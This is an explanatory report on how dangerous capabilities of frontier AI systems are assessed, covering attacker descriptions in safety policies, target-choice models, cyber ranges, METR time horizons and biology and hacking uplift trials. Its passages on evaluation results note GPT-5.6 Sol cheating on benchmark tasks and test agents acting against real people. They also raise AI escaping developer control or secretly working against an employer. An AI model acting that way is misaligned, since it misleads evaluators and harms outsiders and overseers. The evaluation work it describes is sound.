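Only Magic's description is detailed enough for a tester to estimate roughly how long to run an exercise and how much to spend on it. Microsoft's policy mentions "low-skilled" attackers in its cyber section without defining them, and the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attackers in either area. These gaps make results hard to compare. Two companies could both report that their models give little help to a low-skilled attacker when one means a teenager and the other a junior programmer. Major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and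 modify, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no such descriptions. These developers particularly need them because they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.

A fuller description of the attacker still does not specify what they could do without the model. OpenAI's policy sets a fixed baseline by comparing a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of policy extracts by the research nonprofit METR.

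At least one of the policies has changed since Zhang's survey. Zhang read version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.3 from May 2026 and a later version 3.4. The newer versions may not describe attackers differently, but Anthropic has changed its description before. For the more severe of its weapons thresholds, version 2.2 referred to "moderately resourced state programs", while version 3.1 gave the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which need not belong to a state.

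Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that Zhang had surveyed. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the framework largely dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

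On 1 September OpenAI was still using the framework, and judged that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level that has suitable tools and access can break into many kinds of well-defended system through weaknesses nobody knew about, and it needs no human direction along the way. At that level, the attacker's own hacking skill matters much less, though a person may still choose the target.

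### How attackers choose

None of Zhang's six attributes covers motive. Two people with the same profile can choose different targets, and most people who could carry out an attack never try.

Expected utility is the simplest model of choice. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and it can reflect money, publicity and the fear of prison. To find the expected utility of an attack, the analyst multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results.

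Suppose some criminals are choosing between a hospital and a dental clinic as their target. They have a 50% chance of success at the hospital, with a payoff of 6, and a 75% chance at the clinic, with a payoff of only 2. Failure at either has a payoff of −2.

- Hospital: 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2
- Clinic: 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1

If the criminals always maximise expected utility, they will attack the hospital every time. Real people are less consistent. They misjudge their chances or overlook an option, and they may have reasons that the analyst doesn't know about. Quantal response allows for this by giving better options a higher probability without making them certain:

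P(i) = exp(λU_i) / Σ exp(λU_j)

Here P(i) is the probability of choosing option i, and U_i is its utility. The sum in the denominator covers all the options. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. With λ = 1, the hospital's term is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the clinic's is exp(1), or about 2.72. Dividing each by their total of 10.11 gives probabilities of 0.73 for the hospital and 0.27 for the clinic.

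| λ | Hospital (utility 2) | Clinic (utility 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The criminals choose almost at random when λ is near zero, and behave almost exactly like the people in the expected-utility model when it is very large.

The difference between the choice models matters when an AI system makes one kind of attack easier. If a new AI system raises the criminals' chance of success at the clinic from 75% to 90%, their expected utility from attacking it rises from 1 to 1.6. Criminals who always maximise expected utility still attack the hospital every time, so the clinic seems as safe as before. Under quantal response with λ = 1, the clinic's share of attacks rises from 27% to 40%.

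The results also depend on how the analyst lists the options. If the clinic has two branches and the analyst enters them as separate targets, each with a utility of 1, their combined share rises from 27% to 42% even though nothing about the clinic has changed. Leaving out the option of attacking nobody is a more serious mistake, because the formula then shows only how attacks are divided between targets, not how many there will be.

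### What experiments with human players found

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*, extended the idea to situations where each person's best choice depends on what someone else does. In their model, both players make quantal-response errors and take each other's errors into account. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from earlier laboratory experiments with simple games. It generally matched people's choices better than Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction, in which every player responds perfectly to the others. In several of the experiments, the estimated λ rose as players gained experience, which is a reason not to treat λ as a fixed trait. A criminal group, for example, may choose targets more carefully on its twentieth attack than on its first.

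Security games apply this kind of model to guards and attackers. The defender has too few guards to protect every target, so the guards follow a partly random schedule. The attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded and chooses one to attack. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker may put guards in the wrong places if the attacker is an ordinary person.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of planning for this in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. Their 547 participants played 11,102 games. The researchers replaced expected utility in the quantal response formula with a "subjective utility", a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. They estimated the weights from people's choices, which allows for players who, for example, worry more about guards than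 the odds justify.

The defender did significantly better with schedules based on this model than with MATCH, which limits how much the defender loses if the attacker departs from the rational choice, without trying to predict what the attacker will choose. Most of the players were online workers, but the researchers also recruited security intelligence experts, who played more rationally. Against the experts, schedules based on the new model still did better than a schedule that assumed perfect rationality, but their advantage over MATCH was smaller.

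These results are good evidence that people depart from perfect rationality in ways a defender can predict. The evidence is weaker for real attackers, who have to guess at the defences and could go to prison if they guess wrong. The researchers also had thousands of choices to learn from, and in a larger version of the game their model improved on MATCH only once it had enough data.

Real attacks seldom provide that much data. Suppose an analyst knows of ten attacks by groups that could choose between the hospital and the clinic, and seven chose the hospital. The best estimate of λ is about 0.85, but a 95% confidence interval for the hospital's share is roughly 35% to 93%. That range fits criminals who choose at random as well as those who nearly always pick the better target. With 700 out of 1,000 attacks, the interval for λ would narrow to about 0.7 to 1.0. An analyst might collect that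 many ransomware cases, but nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks.

Even a large record has limits, because the analyst usually has to guess the utilities as well. Doubling every utility and halving λ gives the same probabilities, so the analyst can't tell from the attacks alone whether the criminals care a great deal and choose carelessly or care less and choose more precisely. Old cases may also mislead the analyst if a new AI system has since changed which attacks are easy.

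With few cases, it is safer to try a range of values for λ and see whether the decision changes. In the example, the hospital is the more likely target for every λ above zero, so the analyst can recommend protecting it first without knowing the exact value. It is harder to decide how much to spend on the clinic, because its share of attacks could be anything from almost none to nearly half.

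## Testing the system itself on dangerous tasks

Once the threat model and the description of the attacker are ready, the assessor can start testing the AI system. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. In the simplest form, testers give the system a task and see how far it gets by itself. Trials that measure how much a system helps people need human participants and take much longer.

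Testers mostly use knowledge questions, expert red-teaming, agent tasks and simulated networks. The later tests in this list are generally more realistic and more expensive, so developers run the cheap ones often and save the expensive ones for models that might be dangerous.

The same test can support different arguments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three:

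- A **relative capability assessment** compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release.
- A **bottleneck assessment** checks whether the model can do a step that stops most attackers.
- A **threat simulation assessment** runs a large part of the attack from start to finish.

If the new model is clearly weaker than the old one, the developer can usually stop after the comparison. Otherwise the developer tests the model on the bottlenecks and, if it gets past all of them, simulates the attack.

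### Knowledge questions

Testers give the model a fixed set of questions, often multiple choice, on subjects such as virology or software flaws. A program compares the answers with a key, and the score is the share the model got right. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Developers also keep private sets, partly because public questions tend to end up in later models' training data.

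A low score on knowledge questions is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, provided it tried to answer and the grading program could read its answers. A high score shows that the model knows the facts, but it may still be unable to use them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) illustrates this gap, because Meta gave the same four models both questions and practical hacking exercises.

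| Model | Cybersecurity questions answered correctly | Hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | Practice machines taken over, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 0 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 0 |

The model that scored highest on the questions solved the fewest challenges, and the one that scored lowest solved the most, so the question scores would have wrongly predicted which model was best at hacking. However, the differences are small, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

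Meta used these results to assess Code World Model's risk relative to existing open-weight models. The model did no better overall than they did, so Meta concluded that releasing it would add little risk. That argument depends on the older models being an acceptable baseline. It also doesn't apply to frontier models, which were far ahead of these four by 2026.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people probe a system as an adversary would. To test for dangerous capabilities, a developer might recruit virologists or professional hackers, give them a scenario from the threat model and ask them to get as much useful help from the model as they can. The experts can follow up on the model's answers, which a fixed list of questions can't do. In the hospital example, a hacker could ask how to find the backups, recognize that the answer was too vague to use, and press for a better one.

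The experts usually judge the answers themselves. Their ratings are more reliable if they use written criteria and a second expert rates the same answers independently. The Frontier Model Forum says that expert red-teaming takes longer than automated testing but can examine complicated scenarios in more depth and gives better evidence about real-world risk.

When an expert red-teamer gets a correct and useful answer from a model, this proves the model can supply it. A novice might not get the same answer, because the expert knew what to ask and which mistakes to correct. If the experts get nothing useful, the result shows only that these people failed in the time they had. Comparing two models is also hard, since the experts and their questions may change between tests. Red-teaming is therefore better for finding out what to test than for tracking progress.

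### Agent tasks

For an agent task, testers connect the model to tools, such as a command line on an isolated computer, and give it a goal. They also limit its time or the number of tokens (small chunks of text) it can read and write. Many cybersecurity tasks are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a program can check.

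The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by AISI, compares models over time on 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

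Passing a test shows that a model can use a particular skill in a simplified setting, unless it has seen the answer before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop, but 39% is a safer guide to how well the model would exploit an unpublished flaw.

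A model can fail a task for reasons other than a lack of skill. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge without trying to solve it, perhaps because of its safety training. Meta also gave the models only two basic tools, which may have limited their performance.

Good scores on separate tasks can also hide an inability to combine them. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, points out that a model may write good code and analyse a network correctly, yet fail when it has to put the steps in order or recover from its own mistakes. Meta found something similar in tests on practice machines. Whenever a model missed a step, Meta gave it the correct result and let it continue. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, but never took over a machine.

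### "The Last Ones"

To test a whole attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without damaging real systems. One range, "The Last Ones", is a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

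The exercise begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it doesn't test phishing or any other way of getting in. The model has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. At one stage it also has to take a program apart to see how it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that uses Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools, issuing commands and reading the results in a loop. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the agent condenses its earlier work when there is too much to process at once. The testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones to give credit for partial progress.

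In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later round of tests in which GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six.

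The newer version of Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version never finished it, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Partial scores can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

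A completed run shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network without human help once it has access. The range, "The Last Ones", has no human defenders and little defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore doesn't test whether the model can avoid being noticed, which real attackers often have to do.

### Why the number of attempts matters

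Three successes in ten may sound unreliable, but an attacker who can try again needs only one. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of failure is 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of succeeding at least once is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97.

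| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.9999 |

Meta used this reasoning when it scored its hacking exercises. It gave each model ten attempts at a challenge and counted a pass if at least one succeeded, because a real attacker would also have several chances. AISI instead averages success over all attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task would score about 65% by Meta's method and 10% by AISI's, so an assessor has to check the scoring method before comparing two reports.

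The formula can easily mislead if the attempts are not independent. Suppose three in ten hospitals have a flaw that a model can always exploit, and the model can't get into the others. Its average success rate is 0.3, but ten attempts on the same hospital are no better than one. A failed attempt may also alert the hospital's staff, who then block the next one. The formula fits best when the attacker has many targets or can retry unnoticed, as a model can in a range that resets after each attempt.

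Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about p. After three successes in ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts could be anywhere from about 50% to almost 100%. For six in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved.

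### A harder network

AISI spent five months building its next major range, Zero Energy, which it expected to last longer. The range simulates a research company with stronger security and, unlike "The Last Ones", has no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had solved the range in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

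The company has separate Windows networks for its offices, its system managers and its researchers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a network connection but no login. Their only instruction was to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password on the research network. They ran experiments on the protected services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

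GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both sums are well below the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur's operation, so an attacker's budget may now be a much weaker guide to what the attacker can do. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which an amateur would have to get around.

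The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better software around the model or help from a skilled person might improve them. But several features made the network easier to attack than AISI intended or than a real one might be. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. The results may therefore overstate the models' chances against a well-defended company, even if the models can do more than the test showed.

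The absence of defenders is especially important. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, the ability to go unnoticed, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy tested this ability only against automatic protection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks unaided, but did not conclude that they could evade a capable security team.

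Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported in October that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Test scores are hard to compare over several years because models eventually solve nearly every task in a set, and testers then have to switch to a harder one. METR gets around this by ranking tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon", or 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. Length here is the time a person would need, so a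 model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much sooner.

The measurement works like this:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets. One contains 66 small pieces of software work that take between one and 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
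2. Time people with the relevant expertise on the tasks.
3. Run the model on the same tasks and record whether it succeeds.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or a stricter level such as 80%.

The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

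Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 1/2.

For the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The odds of success are then 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Solving for t gives:

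80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386/β)

A hypothetical example shows why the second figure is useful. Systems A and B both have a 50% horizon of eight hours, but A's success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

| Time a skilled person needs | System A (β = 0.693) | System B (β = 0.347) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

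System A's 80% horizon is two hours, while system B's is 30 minutes. An assessor who saw only the 50% figure would think them equally capable. Which figure matters more depends on the threat model. A criminal who can easily retry might need a success rate of only 50% or even less. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control might be caught after one mistake, so even an 80% horizon could overstate the length of task it can safely attempt.

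### The latest horizons and the limits of the tasks

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The range is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%, and one or two extra successes can move the estimate by many hours. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

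In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, had reached a time horizon of about one human working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come second-hand from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal adds that the models still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

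Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, but more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. With a doubling time of four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the work without cheating, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. METR did not consider either figure robust. An assessor should report both, along with how the model cheated, which may be useful evidence about its behaviour.

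AISI applies the same method to hacking, using an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend.

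AISI's tasks also became too easy. The longest would take a person 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable from one year to the next, but the resulting horizon understates what an attacker could achieve with more tokens.

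### Objections to the time horizon

As Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, the tasks are much cleaner than real work. METR's own list of differences includes automatic scoring, few limits on resources, no other agents to work with or against, and little punishment for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues rated how "messy" each task was and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This supports METR's trend more than the number of hours it gives for any particular model.

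Estimates from real work give a much shorter time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Still, OpenAI's figures also rose quickly, from 23% and 13% in March.

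The strength of this objection depends on the harm being assessed. Stealing data from a network is a long task with a clear result, much like METR's tasks, so a benchmark may be a reasonable guide to whether a system can do it. METR's tasks are a poor guide to whether a system could secretly work against an employer for months, because that would require judgement and leave little room for mistakes.

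METR has responded to the shortage of long tasks by adding more. Its January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, also removed some flawed tasks, as the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* notes. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. This makes the other main objection more pressing, because it is expensive to pay a group of experts to spend weeks on each task.

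Witkin objects that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short summary of the original study, reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, which would not happen if the timings were mostly noise. AISI, which timed people on just over a third of its hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, also considers human times more objective than other measures of difficulty.

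Some errors in the timings would not affect the trend. If every task took a skilled person half as long as METR thought, each model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious, because the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

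## Measuring how much a system helps a person

A model's performance on a task alone may not show how much it helps a person, who might be able to do the parts the model can't or might not know what to ask it. Researchers measure this help with an uplift trial. They assign people at random to work with or without an AI system, give both groups the same task and compare the results. If people chose for themselves, those who picked AI might also be more skilled or determined. Random assignment tends to even out such differences when the groups are large enough.

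The name "uplift" is slightly misleading, because some trials find that AI doesn't help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore avoids it as its main label.

Researchers report uplift in three ways, which are easy to confuse. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ is the rate with it, they are:

- Difference: p₁ − p₀
- Risk ratio: p₁ / p₀
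- Odds ratio: [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the difference is 10 percentage points, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.25. The two ratios differ more when success is common. For example, in the protocol-writing study that CSIS describes, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of success. If half of the people without AI had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high.

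### Choosing a stand-in for the attacker

Each design choice is also an assumption about the threat actor. Zhang, who proposed the six attributes for describing attackers, recommends fixing these assumptions before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for these studies, so they recruit people who resemble them in the ways that seem to matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns against choosing participants for convenience, because an AI company's employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and people with security clearance may know too much about the subject.

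*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led from RAND, draws on interviews with 16 people who had experience running uplift trials. One interviewee expected a person who had never used AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial whose participants haven't practised using AI is therefore poor evidence of how much it would help an attacker who has taken the time to learn.

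The control group's tools represent what the attacker would use without the AI system. Some researchers allow only an internet search, while others provide specialist software or a human expert. It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. One interviewee pointed out that anyone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug by themselves.

A trial's time limit reflects an assumption about how long an attacker would keep trying. A one-day exercise represents an attacker who gives up quickly, while a trial lasting months allows for a more patient one. But longer trials give participants more chances to share tips or break the rules.

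Finally, the researchers decide what counts as success. They usually have to pick one route to the harm to keep the trial manageable, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on another.

### Two trials of mid-2025 models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial that CSIS also describes, which tested novices in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices on questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity.

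| Design choice | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments | A beginner |
| Control group | Internet access, with AI, email and messaging blocked | Internet access, with AI forbidden | Has no AI and little or no expert help |
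| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Will work for two months, or for a day or two |
| Resources | An equipped laboratory, and AI models without their safety filters | A computer, and AI models with safeguards | Already has a laboratory, or needs only information |
| Success | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Correct answers and working solutions | Must do the physical work, or only needs to know how |

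The laboratory tasks used harmless materials to imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But 69% of the AI group succeeded at one core task, growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

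Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The most plausible reading is a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit, and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracy figures, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give a ratio of roughly 3.5. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

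The sample was smaller than readers might assume from the number of answers. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without AI. The other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each.

AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks, where the control group averaged 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that explained the method, and they suspect this removed most of the benefit AI could have added. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain. Still, it illustrates that uplift can depend heavily on what the control group already has.

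### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core laboratory tasks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, so the result doesn't show that AI made no difference.

The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The control group's rate was 6.6%, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The data are consistent with AI being either a serious hindrance or a great help.

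The significance test leads to the same conclusion. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 to show a significant improvement. Twelve successes would have been a rate of 15.6%, more than double the control group's, but the difference would not have been significant.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues wanted 90% power and planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. The work turned out to be much harder than they expected, and 6.6% of the control group completed it. They calculated that, at this rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 12%.

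The trial is more informative about how often novices succeed at all. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate is about 2% to 13%, which is below both the 40% that the researchers had planned for and the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. Most novices like these would probably have failed to finish within eight weeks even with the best AI models of mid-2025. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker, who would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks together.

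Uplift in a laboratory isn't a direct measure of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Why both results can be true

Both teams used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference between the trials. One explanation is that a model can supply the whole answer to a written question, but a person still has to do laboratory work by hand. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

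The two teams also defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues could credit a novice for each correct answer. In the laboratory, someone who did very well on one core task but failed another counted as a failure. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in another core task, which a novice may not know enough to notice. The models could therefore help novices with one task while barely changing the number who finish all the core tasks.

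Statistical power also matters. When few people succeed, an improvement from 5% to 17% is easier to detect from many answers per person than from a single result each.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing written estimates directly with laboratory ones. It recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. An assessor can then use the result for whichever step is the bottleneck.

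### How quickly the results go out of date

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a hacking trial they ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks. Completion rates mostly did not differ significantly between participants with AI and those without it, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks.

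RAND published these results in May 2026, but advances in AI had already made them out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running models available in April. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The difficulty of the attacks was therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but the test had no novice participants, so it doesn't show how many beginners would manage to install and use the agent.

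When an agent can do nearly all the work, a trial in which people use a chatbot may underestimate the danger because the person limits what the system achieves. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in 2025, when models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

A model can also change during a trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model refused more requests after an unannounced update. Researchers can prevent this if the developer gives them a fixed version. Even then, they won't know how much people will achieve with the model after a few years of practice, which safety decisions often depend on.

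A senior author on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so repeating it for every release would be impractical. He proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy. Waiting months for a result is reasonable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which isn't possible with an open-weight model.

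Anthropic has run small trials with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, but they tested only written plans, not laboratory work. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a plan for difficult laboratory work on a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the plan fail.

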